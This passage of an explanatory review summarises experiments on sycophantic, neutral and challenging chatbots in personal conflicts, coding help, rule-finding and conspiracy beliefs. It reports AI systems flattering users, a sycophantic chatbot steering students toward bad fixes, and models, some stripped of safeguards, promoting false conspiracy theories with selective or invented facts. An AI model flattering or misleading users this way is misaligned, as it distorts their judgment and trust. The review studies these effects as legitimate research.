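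Warmth made some difference to trust. Among people who read machine-like replies, the agreeing ones scored 0.61 points higher on trust in the chatbot's moral character. A warm style reduced that gap by an estimated 0.57 points, nearly all of it, though the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a point. Warmth had no such effect on intention to return, quality ratings or trust in the chatbot's competence.

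In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, GPT-4o wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as written by a person and others as written by an AI. Participants who thought a person had written the advice trusted it more, and their intention to return to the adviser was 0.67 points higher. But the label made no significant difference to how much the advice changed their judgment. People who are wary of AI advice may therefore wrongly assume that it has little influence on them.

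People also failed to notice which chatbots were flattering them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the agreeing and disapproving chatbots "objective" or "fair" about equally often. The more objective people thought the chatbot was, the more its agreement convinced them that they were right.

### Did agreement or disapproval make the difference?

Cheng and colleagues compared two opposite verdicts and collected participants' ratings afterwards, so the gap between the groups could have arisen because agreement made people surer of themselves, disapproval made them less sure, or both. Ratings from people who had read no reply would have shown which.

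In the imagined conflicts of the first experiment, much of the two-point gap may have come from flattery doing harm rather than from disapproval doing good. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, and many participants probably thought so too before they read a reply. A disapproving reply would then have added little, while an agreeing one gave them a reason to change their minds. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by stopping its chatbot from taking the user's side, without making it argue.

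Ratings of how right people feel measure only part of what they gain from disagreement. A man can remain sure he was right to miss his brother's wedding and still understand for the first time why his brother is angry. He might then apologise for the hurt without regretting the decision, and his rating of how right he was would not change.

### When people discuss a problem they care about

People have little reason to argue with a chatbot about a set dilemma, because they know only what the researchers have told them about it. In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) instead had 438 people each choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article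 on the experiment, describes the results.

People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more detail, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

This result is hopeful for chatbots that challenge users, although a person can think hard about a problem without changing their view. It probably helped that people were discussing their own lives, because they could add details that someone reading about a stranger's problem wouldn't know. When a chatbot asks why you haven't called your boyfriend, you can tell it about last month's argument, and explaining the argument may make you think about it again.

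However, people can feel that they have learned something when they haven't. Suppose a chatbot suggests to a man that his wife is distant because she resents his new job. If he had never thought of this, he may feel that he understands her much better. But if she is really worried about her mother's health, he now understands her less well. As in the political conversations, longer replies don't show that someone has learned something either.

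Researchers could measure whether users learn from these conversations if they could reach the other person. For example, they could ask a husband before and after the chat what his wife is upset about, ask her separately, and check whether his answer moved closer to hers. If it did after a chatbot challenged him, the chatbot would have improved his judgment. Measuring his confidence or enjoyment would not reveal this improvement.

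People liked and enjoyed the default chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment about as much as the validating one, and put similar effort into their replies to it. This fits the finding that commercial models endorse people's actions about as often as the agreeing chatbot built by Cheng and colleagues. In the experiments on political opinions, by contrast, the default chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Default chatbots may favor the user more in personal matters, where few facts on record could contradict the user's account.

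Lee says Hall and Hart are inclined to blame chatbots' agreeableness on people's wish for validation, rather than blame chatbots for making people think less. Hall and Hart's experiment shows that people enjoy validation, but it can't show that this enjoyment shaped the models. The research on human ratings described earlier found only a modest preference for agreeable answers.

### A chatbot hears only one side

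A chatbot usually can't tell when someone's account of a quarrel leaves something out, though a friend who knows both people often can. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out that a chatbot has only one person's account and can build a coherent, confident interpretation from it while missing the history, the balance of power between the two people or what the other person said.

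This is a serious objection to a chatbot that firmly tells people they are in the wrong, but it also applies to one that agrees with them. People tend to describe their own motives generously and may leave out the remark that started the argument. An adviser who knows this should be more hesitant to take the user's side than the story alone would suggest.

Some users, though, leave out facts that would count in their favour. A woman whose partner loses his temper whenever she sees her friends might ask a chatbot how she can be more considerate. She might leave out most of what he does, perhaps because she has come to think of it as normal. A chatbot instructed to condemn the user's behaviour would tell her that she was being selfish. She might then agree that she should apologise and change something about herself, which would count as an improvement on the scale that Cheng and colleagues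 used to measure willingness to repair. The best way to challenge her would be to question whether she had done anything wrong.

How firmly a chatbot should disagree therefore depends on whether the other side of the story could change the answer. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models thousands of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, including one from someone thinking of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. Across these statements, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. Nothing the supervisor might add would make the forgery acceptable, so a chatbot has good grounds to object plainly, as it does when someone leaves trash in the park.

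In most quarrels, a chatbot can't tell who is right from one person's account. If a user says that her sister overreacted to a forgotten birthday, the answer depends on what the sister expected and what happened in other years. The chatbot can still challenge the parts of the user's account it has reason to doubt, without pretending to know the sister's side. It might say that one forgotten birthday rarely explains so much anger and ask whether this had happened before. It could also make its judgment conditional, by saying that an apology would be reasonable if the sister had invited her and she had promised to come.

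People often heard neutral replies as agreement, so staying neutral is not enough. An undecided chatbot should probably say so, and say which missing fact would change its view. It is uncertain whether users would take notice. According to its title, the warning-label study mentioned earlier found that labels "shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence", so a general reminder that the chatbot has heard only one side may not achieve much. A specific question about the sister might do more, because the user has to think about her to answer it.

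A chatbot doesn't need the other person's account to accept a user's feelings. A user who says he felt humiliated at dinner almost certainly did, but validating that feeling doesn't settle whether his wife meant to humiliate him. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) makes a similar point about psychotherapy, where part of the skill is "knowing when to validate and when not to". The disapproving chatbots in these experiments were instructed to reject people's actions, so the results don't show how people would respond to a chatbot that accepted their feelings and questioned only their conclusions.

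Daniel (2026) reports for NPR that Cheng advises against using AI as a substitute for conversations with other people, especially difficult ones. A chatbot can follow that advice without deciding who was right by helping the user work out what to ask her sister, who knows the side of the story that the chatbot hasn't heard.

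## Do people get used to a chatbot that challenges them?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single sitting, and first impressions may not predict how people feel later. People who dislike a challenging chatbot at first may come to value it, or may stop using it. In the longest randomized trial to include a challenging chatbot, people talked to one for three weeks. Their ratings of it showed little sign of improving, but didn't fall sharply.

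### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They analysed results from 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each 7 to 20 turns long, choosing from 16 personal topics such as careers, habits and relationships. Those without one only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

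All three versions used the November 2024 release of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, format and style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views. The challenging version looked for faults in sensible plans as well as foolish ones. The trial therefore tests whether people get used to constant challenge, which is probably harder to tolerate than occasional, well-founded disagreement.

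The researchers checked in three ways whether the versions behaved as intended, and all three checks showed that they did. They ran benchmark tests beforehand, had a language model grade a sample of the actual conversations, and asked participants at the end how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. The last check was worthwhile because many people in the experiment with partisan chatbots had not noticed that a polite chatbot was disagreeing with them.

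### The challenging version did not catch up

After each conversation, people rated how understood they felt, how helpful the chatbot had been, their mood, their certainty and whether they meant to act on the advice. The agreeing version scored higher than the challenging one on all five. The table compares the agreeing version with each of the others, including on outcomes measured weekly or at the end.

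| Outcome | Agreeing compared with neutral | Agreeing compared with challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher | Higher |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Higher | Higher |
| Mood afterwards | Better | Better |
| Intention to act on the advice | Stronger | Stronger |
| Certainty about one's own view | No significant difference | Higher |
| Emotional well-being | No difference found | No difference found |
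| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | Not in the main results |
| Satisfaction with other people's company | Lower | Not in the main results |
| Preference for the chatbot's advice over that of friends and family | Stronger | Not in the main results |

People who had heard a chatbot object to their reasoning a dozen times did not come to like the experience more, but they didn't come to find it much worse. Only one of the five ratings, feeling understood, rose over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it rose for the agreeing and neutral versions, more steeply for the agreeing one, so the challenging version apparently fell further behind. The other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

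The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, which may have made their challenges more tiresome. A friend who has questioned your plans for weeks remembers which objections you have already answered, but the chatbots started again each time.

### Did people's judgment improve?

In the three-week trial, people with the agreeing chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. This suggests that challenge lowered certainty more than agreement raised it. Disapproval may therefore have contributed more than agreement to the gap that Cheng and colleagues found in how right people felt.

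An additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict once with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. The agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their comparison chatbot's disapproval.

Nobody checked whether the participants' plans were good, so their lower certainty may or may not have been an improvement. The researchers did analyse the advice, and found that the agreeing version gave more self-focused advice that was less considerate of others than the neutral and challenging versions did. Yet people were more inclined to act on the agreeing version's advice. The challenging group may have received better advice and been less willing to use it, or they may have had less to act on,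 since knowing the flaws in a plan isn't the same as knowing what to do next.

The trial's broader measures provide little evidence about challenge, because the main results compare agreement with neutrality. The differences were modest. Ibrahim and colleagues had named four primary outcomes in advance, and three showed no significant difference between the agreeing and neutral groups: intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one's views may be wrong), how understood people felt by other humans, and how favourably they rated themselves against others. The difference in intellectual humility was almost zero (*d* = 0.01).

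The agreeing chatbot did affect the fourth outcome. People usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the agreeing group than in the neutral group. The agreeing group also felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions but spent no less time with other people.

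Well-being is the only broad outcome for which the paper's main text mentions the challenging chatbot. The agreeing group ended up no happier than the neutral or challenging groups, although the agreeing chatbot had put people in a better mood after each conversation. All the chatbots may have improved well-being slightly compared with having none, but the evidence is weak. The result offers some reassurance to companies worried that challenging users would make them unhappy, at least over three weeks.

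### Why few people dropped out

In the three chatbot groups, 84.3% of people finished all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.36). This is weak evidence that people will put up with a challenging chatbot, because the participants had a financial reason to stay. Ibrahim and colleagues paid them a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus, spread over the three weeks, for completing every session. Outside an experiment, users lose no money by leaving and can easily switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

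The comparison between groups was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. With about 350 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two of them. The analysis assumed that people who dropped out would have answered much like similar people who stayed. If some dropped out because they hated being challenged, the average ratings make the challenging chatbot look more acceptable than it was.

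### Given the choice, most people picked agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions. Each participant described a personal situation, discussed it with each chatbot for three turns, and picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The chatbots appeared in random order, labelled Model A, Model B and Model C. The agreeing version won 54.6% of the votes, whatever topic people had chosen. The published test statistic implies that the challenging version received either 20.4% or 25%, and the third version received the rest.

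People who chose the agreeing version were more likely than the rest to say their version understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. In the political experiments, people called challenging chatbots highly biased, but that group included everyone who used one, not just people who had picked it over two others.

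People's choices differ from what they say they want from a chatbot. In another of the studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be when discussing a problem with either a chatbot or someone close to them. Understanding (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) mattered much more to people when they came from someone close to them than from a chatbot. People valued practical advice about equally from both.

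But when 391 other people discussed a problem with an agreeing or neutral chatbot, they rated the agreeing one higher for understanding (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), and about the same for practical advice. If a chatbot is less comforting but gives better advice, users may give it little credit for the advice, because these participants didn't seem to notice much difference in advice between the two chatbots.

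The comfort of an agreeing chatbot may also lead people to seek less challenge from others. In a study of 592 people, those who talked to an agreeing chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough than those who used a neutral one (*d* = 0.26). They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand it would take more effort (*d* = 0.18). These effects are small, but if they lead someone to skip talking to a friend or relative, that person loses a listener who might have disagreed with them.

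Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles won't solve the problem and that developers need to change the models themselves. The result supports them to the extent that most people would leave an agreeable setting on. However, users can't find out in three turns whether being challenged helps. A more informative study would offer the same choice to people who had used all three versions for several weeks.

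### People did get used to a colder chatbot

A longer trial gives some reason to distrust choices people make after a brief encounter with a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make versions that ranged from warm and chatty to cold and formal. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed personal interest in the user. Warmth is different from agreement, and a cold chatbot doesn't necessarily challenge users, but this is the closest evidence on whether people adapt to a less pleasant manner.

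In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People found both about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train chatbots on people's short-term preferences will overestimate how much users like warmth in the long run.

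The agreeing version kept its lead in the three-week trial, which suggests that the same is not true of agreement. This may be because a chatbot's jokes and claims about its feelings become familiar, while agreement always concerns whatever the user has just said. The two trials also differ on whether people feel more understood over time. That feeling rose in the agreeing and neutral groups studied by Ibrahim and colleagues, but a measure combining it with feeling connected fell by 1.7 points a week across the versions tested by Kirk and colleagues.

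Kirk and colleagues also gave some of the chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. Such access might matter more for a chatbot that raises objections, but the result makes it less likely that the challenging version did poorly only because it lacked this access.

Enjoyment may not predict whether people come back. In the British trial, people became sadder about their conversations ending as the weeks passed, even with the cold versions of the chatbot. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. A challenging chatbot with mediocre ratings might keep some users who would miss it.

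### What might make challenge easier to accept?

Most other long trials haven't tested whether people get used to being challenged. For example, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared text and voice chatbots over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. One small study followed people using Socrates 2.0, a chatbot that borrows from cognitive behavioural therapy and asks questions to help users re-examine their beliefs. According to *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, 61 people used it 6.7 times on average and rated its acceptability 4.16 out of 5. The researchers planned to survey them a month after they started, according to the study's protocol, *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*.

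These ratings show that some people will return to a chatbot that questions them. But about three-quarters of the participants had been in therapy, so they may have been unusually open to being questioned, and the study didn't compare the chatbot with a more agreeable one. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) notes that repeated use also exposed the chatbot's repetitive questioning and limited depth. People may tire of predictable challenges even if they don't mind being challenged.

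A chatbot's good track record might help people accept its challenges more than familiarity does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received feedback over four rounds with an AI assistant. When a helpful assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first round and 95% in the fourth. For an assistant that was sometimes unhelpful, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. People's stated trust in the two assistants differed little, though. They rated the helpful one 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and the other 3.9.

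Participants in the three-week trial got no such feedback from the researchers, and people seldom get it quickly in everyday life. Someone whose chatbot questions their plan to lend money to a cousin may not find out for a year whether the doubts were justified, and until then knows only that the conversation was less pleasant than it could have been.

Chess players find out much sooner whether a criticism was fair, because a bad move often loses the game. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research by Riedl and Bogert that tracked how players used feedback from AI over time. Some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with the feedback.

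## Can a chatbot's disagreement correct factual mistakes?

On tasks where researchers can tell who is right, chatbots that contradict people's mistakes can make their beliefs more accurate, and they seem to lose little trust by doing so. These tasks include repairing a computer program, finding a hidden rule and judging whether the moon landing was faked, but not most quarrels or political arguments. However, a chatbot can use the same methods to persuade people of things that are false.

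### Beginners repairing a faulty program

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two short machine-learning programs to repair. One predicted incomes and the other predicted wine quality, and the researchers had planted four errors in each. The students knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts. Each student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, and nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

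Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model that had the solutions read each message first and gave the chatbot a list of the student's misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and tended to correct these mistakes, while the other had instructions to support the student's ideas. For example, if a student asked how to fix underfitting (a model too simple for its data) when the real problem was overfitting, the less sycophantic chatbot would probably correct the student, while the other would help fix the wrong problem.

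The researchers scored the repaired programs on fresh data with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

Before and after each session, students also rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. The less sycophantic chatbot significantly weakened their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one did not. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct, so the students had learned to doubt selectively. However, the number of correct beliefs they ended up with did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so correction mostly changed how strongly they held their beliefs.

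Students asked both chatbots about the same number of mistaken questions and relied on both to a similar degree. But they followed bad advice in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student spent several turns trying to run irrelevant code from the sycophantic chatbot, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Despite this, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Seventeen of the 24 didn't notice that one was more agreeable, and some blamed their poor results on how they had phrased their questions. Students did feel that the less sycophantic chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. Corrections still reduced trust in the chatbot in individual cases. A student who rejected an accurate correction later rated the chatbot as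 unreliable because they still believed it was wrong.

The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. It probably exaggerates the benefit of correction, because ordinary chatbots don't have a list of the user's misconceptions based on the solutions. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to begin with their own guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with.

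### How agreement can mislead a rational person

The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment gave bad advice, but a chatbot can also mislead people with examples that are all correct. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. They imagine a Bayesian learner, who multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one.

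The learner sees some evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and gives her an example drawn at random from the real world. As the examples accumulate, she settles on the hypothesis that best predicts them, which will be the true one if it is among those she considers. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example as if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as a random one from the real world.

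Suppose she is trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. She gives a probability of 60% to a narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", and 40% to a broad one, "any three even numbers". The broad rule is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one in five random triples of even numbers goes up by two. She proposes the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. The narrow rule always produces triples like this, while the broad one does so a fifth of the time, so her new probability for the narrow rule is

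(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88.

A second example of the same kind raises her confidence in the wrong rule to 97%. But she has learned nothing, because the chatbot would have shown her these triples whichever rule was correct. If she had known how it chose them, she would have stayed at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such exchanges leave the average belief of a group of learners unchanged. If *d*₀ is the first evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example, the expected value of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) equals *p*(*h* | *d*₀) for every hypothesis *h*. For example, in a group of 100 learners with the probabilities above, 60 would propose the narrow rule and 40 the broad one. The 60 all see a triple that goes up by two, and their belief in the narrow rule rises to 88%. The other 40 see random even numbers. By chance, eight of them get a triple that goes up by two and also move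 to 88%, while 32 get one that rules out the narrow rule and drop to zero. The average across all 100 is still 60%.

An unbiased chatbot would show everyone random even numbers. Eighty of the 100 would rule out the narrow rule at once, and average belief in it would fall to about 18%.

### The hidden-rule game

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who played a similar game with GPT-5.1. They first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then gave them another triple, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. The table shows how many people found it and how their confidence changed between the first and last rounds on a 100-point scale.

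| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from triples of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players found the rule about as rarely with the default chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Players who saw random examples found it five times as often. With a fifth version, instructed to praise and validate the player, 11.8% found the rule.

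Contradiction lowered people's confidence, but it didn't help them find the rule significantly more often than confirmation did (*p* = 0.143). A chatbot that simply looks for counterexamples may leave people less sure without making them much more likely to be right. This could be partly because a counterexample to one wrong guess may fit the next one. For example, 2-8-14 contradicts "going up by two" but fits "going up by equal steps". Random examples are more likely to break both patterns.

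People who saw random examples became much less confident, which was mostly justified, since seven in ten still hadn't found the rule. But some may have disliked the experience, as 16.1% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Batista and Griffiths don't report trust ratings, so it isn't clear why people left.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

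People who believe that the government staged the September 11 attacks may have defended that belief for years, so they are probably more attached to it than to a guess about even numbers. Many psychologists thought that evidence would do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had rarely heard evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing.

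Researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A model summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Most then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The others discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

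After a conversation of about eight minutes, belief had fallen by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people whose theory the chatbot disputed ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought the theory more likely false than true. When the researchers contacted participants from this experiment again after ten days and two months, belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation.

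This was mostly an improvement in judgment, because the chatbot's arguments were nearly all accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The chatbot also did not lower belief when a participant named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Only 1.2% of cases involved real conspiracies, so the estimated effect is very imprecise, but it differed significantly from the effect on false theories. If the chatbot had only made people more suspicious of conspiracy claims in general, belief in the real ones should have fallen too.

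The participants were paid volunteers, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would seek out such a conversation.

### Facts did most of the work

The original chatbot was well informed, polite, wordy and responsive, and any of these qualities might have changed people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed them one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2.

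| Version of the chatbot | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original | 10.9 |
| Instructed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Instructed to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
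| Original | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the instruction to avoid facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot given that instruction built as much rapport as the original and used stories and appeals to empathy instead. It made only 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The version instructed to inform people tried much less to build rapport than the original but was just as effective.

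The first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the original effect, so tone and length may still matter somewhat. The instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these people needed most. But a company could apparently announce that its chatbot will disagree with users and still keep most of the benefit.

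People may be more likely to abandon a back-and-forth conversation than a single message. In the second experiment, 5.1% of people assigned to the full conversation left before giving their final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who read one message and 2.4% of those who chatted about something else. Few people left in any group, but the difference is a reason to keep corrections short.

New conspiracy theories spread just after a shocking event, when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, talking with a chatbot about the conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. It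 also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did, which suggests that answering a person's own reasons helps more than presenting the facts alone.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on the point that missing information doesn't prove a plot. When someone else tried to kill Trump two months later, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, the chatbot had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

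### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

A chatbot's ability to correct people does not seem to depend on their seeing it as a machine with no side to defend. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the chatbot wrote like a person. Neither change significantly affected how much the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs. In the expert group, 21% suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them did not alter the result.

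A later experiment suggests that labelling a chatbot as an AI can make it less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a human. People also saw the labelled AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom, although both versions had the same instructions.

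Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, which may have left a more trusting comparison group. They suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on health. Whatever explains the difference between the two experiments, neither supports the idea that correction works because people defer to machines.

Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments for *Just the Facts* and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger fall in belief. But belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given the strongest reason to see the AI as politically biased found it less persuasive (*d* = −0.31), trusted AI chatbots slightly less (*d* = −0.10), and were less willing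 to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20).

### Why correction works better on facts

A chatbot may know far more than the user about a faulty program or a theory about the moon landing, so its disagreement can give the user information they lacked. In a quarrel, the user knows most of what happened and the chatbot has heard only one side. Users can also check some of what a chatbot says about factual matters. The students repairing programs could run their code and see whether its score had improved, but someone whose chatbot criticizes their part in an argument with their sister has no such test.

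When a chatbot changes someone's mind on a factual question, a researcher, and sometimes the user, can tell whether the change was an improvement. Nobody can tell this for the part of a political opinion that rests on values. Chatbots don't necessarily change people's minds more on factual questions, since people also judged personal conflicts very differently after disapproving replies than after agreeing ones, and one-sided facts moved political attitudes.

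Attachment to a belief seems to make it harder to correct, even when facts are available. In the original conspiracy experiments, the conversation lowered belief by only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Boissin and colleagues found that belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, while mistaken beliefs that involved no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5. The supply of counterevidence therefore can't fully explain how much a belief changes.

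### The same methods work for false claims

If facts persuade people because they seem relevant and specific, invented facts might work just as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot that was allowed to lie then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

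In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that was not significant. The ordinary version had about the same effect. The truth had an advantage only among people who changed their minds a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

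People in that experiment rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more highly than the one that argued against it. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other chatbot's, and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot promoted the theory and by 0.37 points after it argued against the theory.

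So people can trust AI more after a disagreement than they did before. These participants were undecided, which probably made it easier for them to hear that the theory was false. But the chatbot that misled people gained even more trust.

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing in favour. It didn't try to promote the theory in about one in seven of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did try, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, much as a chatbot can mislead someone about a hidden rule with correct examples.

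A fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards in place. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. So companies can build models that resist such instructions.

Correction also worked on the beliefs the chatbot had just created. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled may never have that second conversation.

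The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to post publicly. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the theory, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post because sharing false content can damage their reputation.

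## Do devil's-advocate assistants improve decisions?

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever its merits. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to look for everything bad about each candidate for sainthood (*How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018). Managers later borrowed the method, hoping to benefit from disagreement without the quarrels, and researchers have now given the role to chatbots. There is little evidence that this improves decisions. In one experiment, a chatbot advocate slightly improved groups' decisions when it argued against another AI's advice, but not when it argued against the group's own view. In another, people working alone decided less accurately with an advocate than with the best alternative, and were reluctant to keep using the advocate.

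### Assigned and sincere dissent

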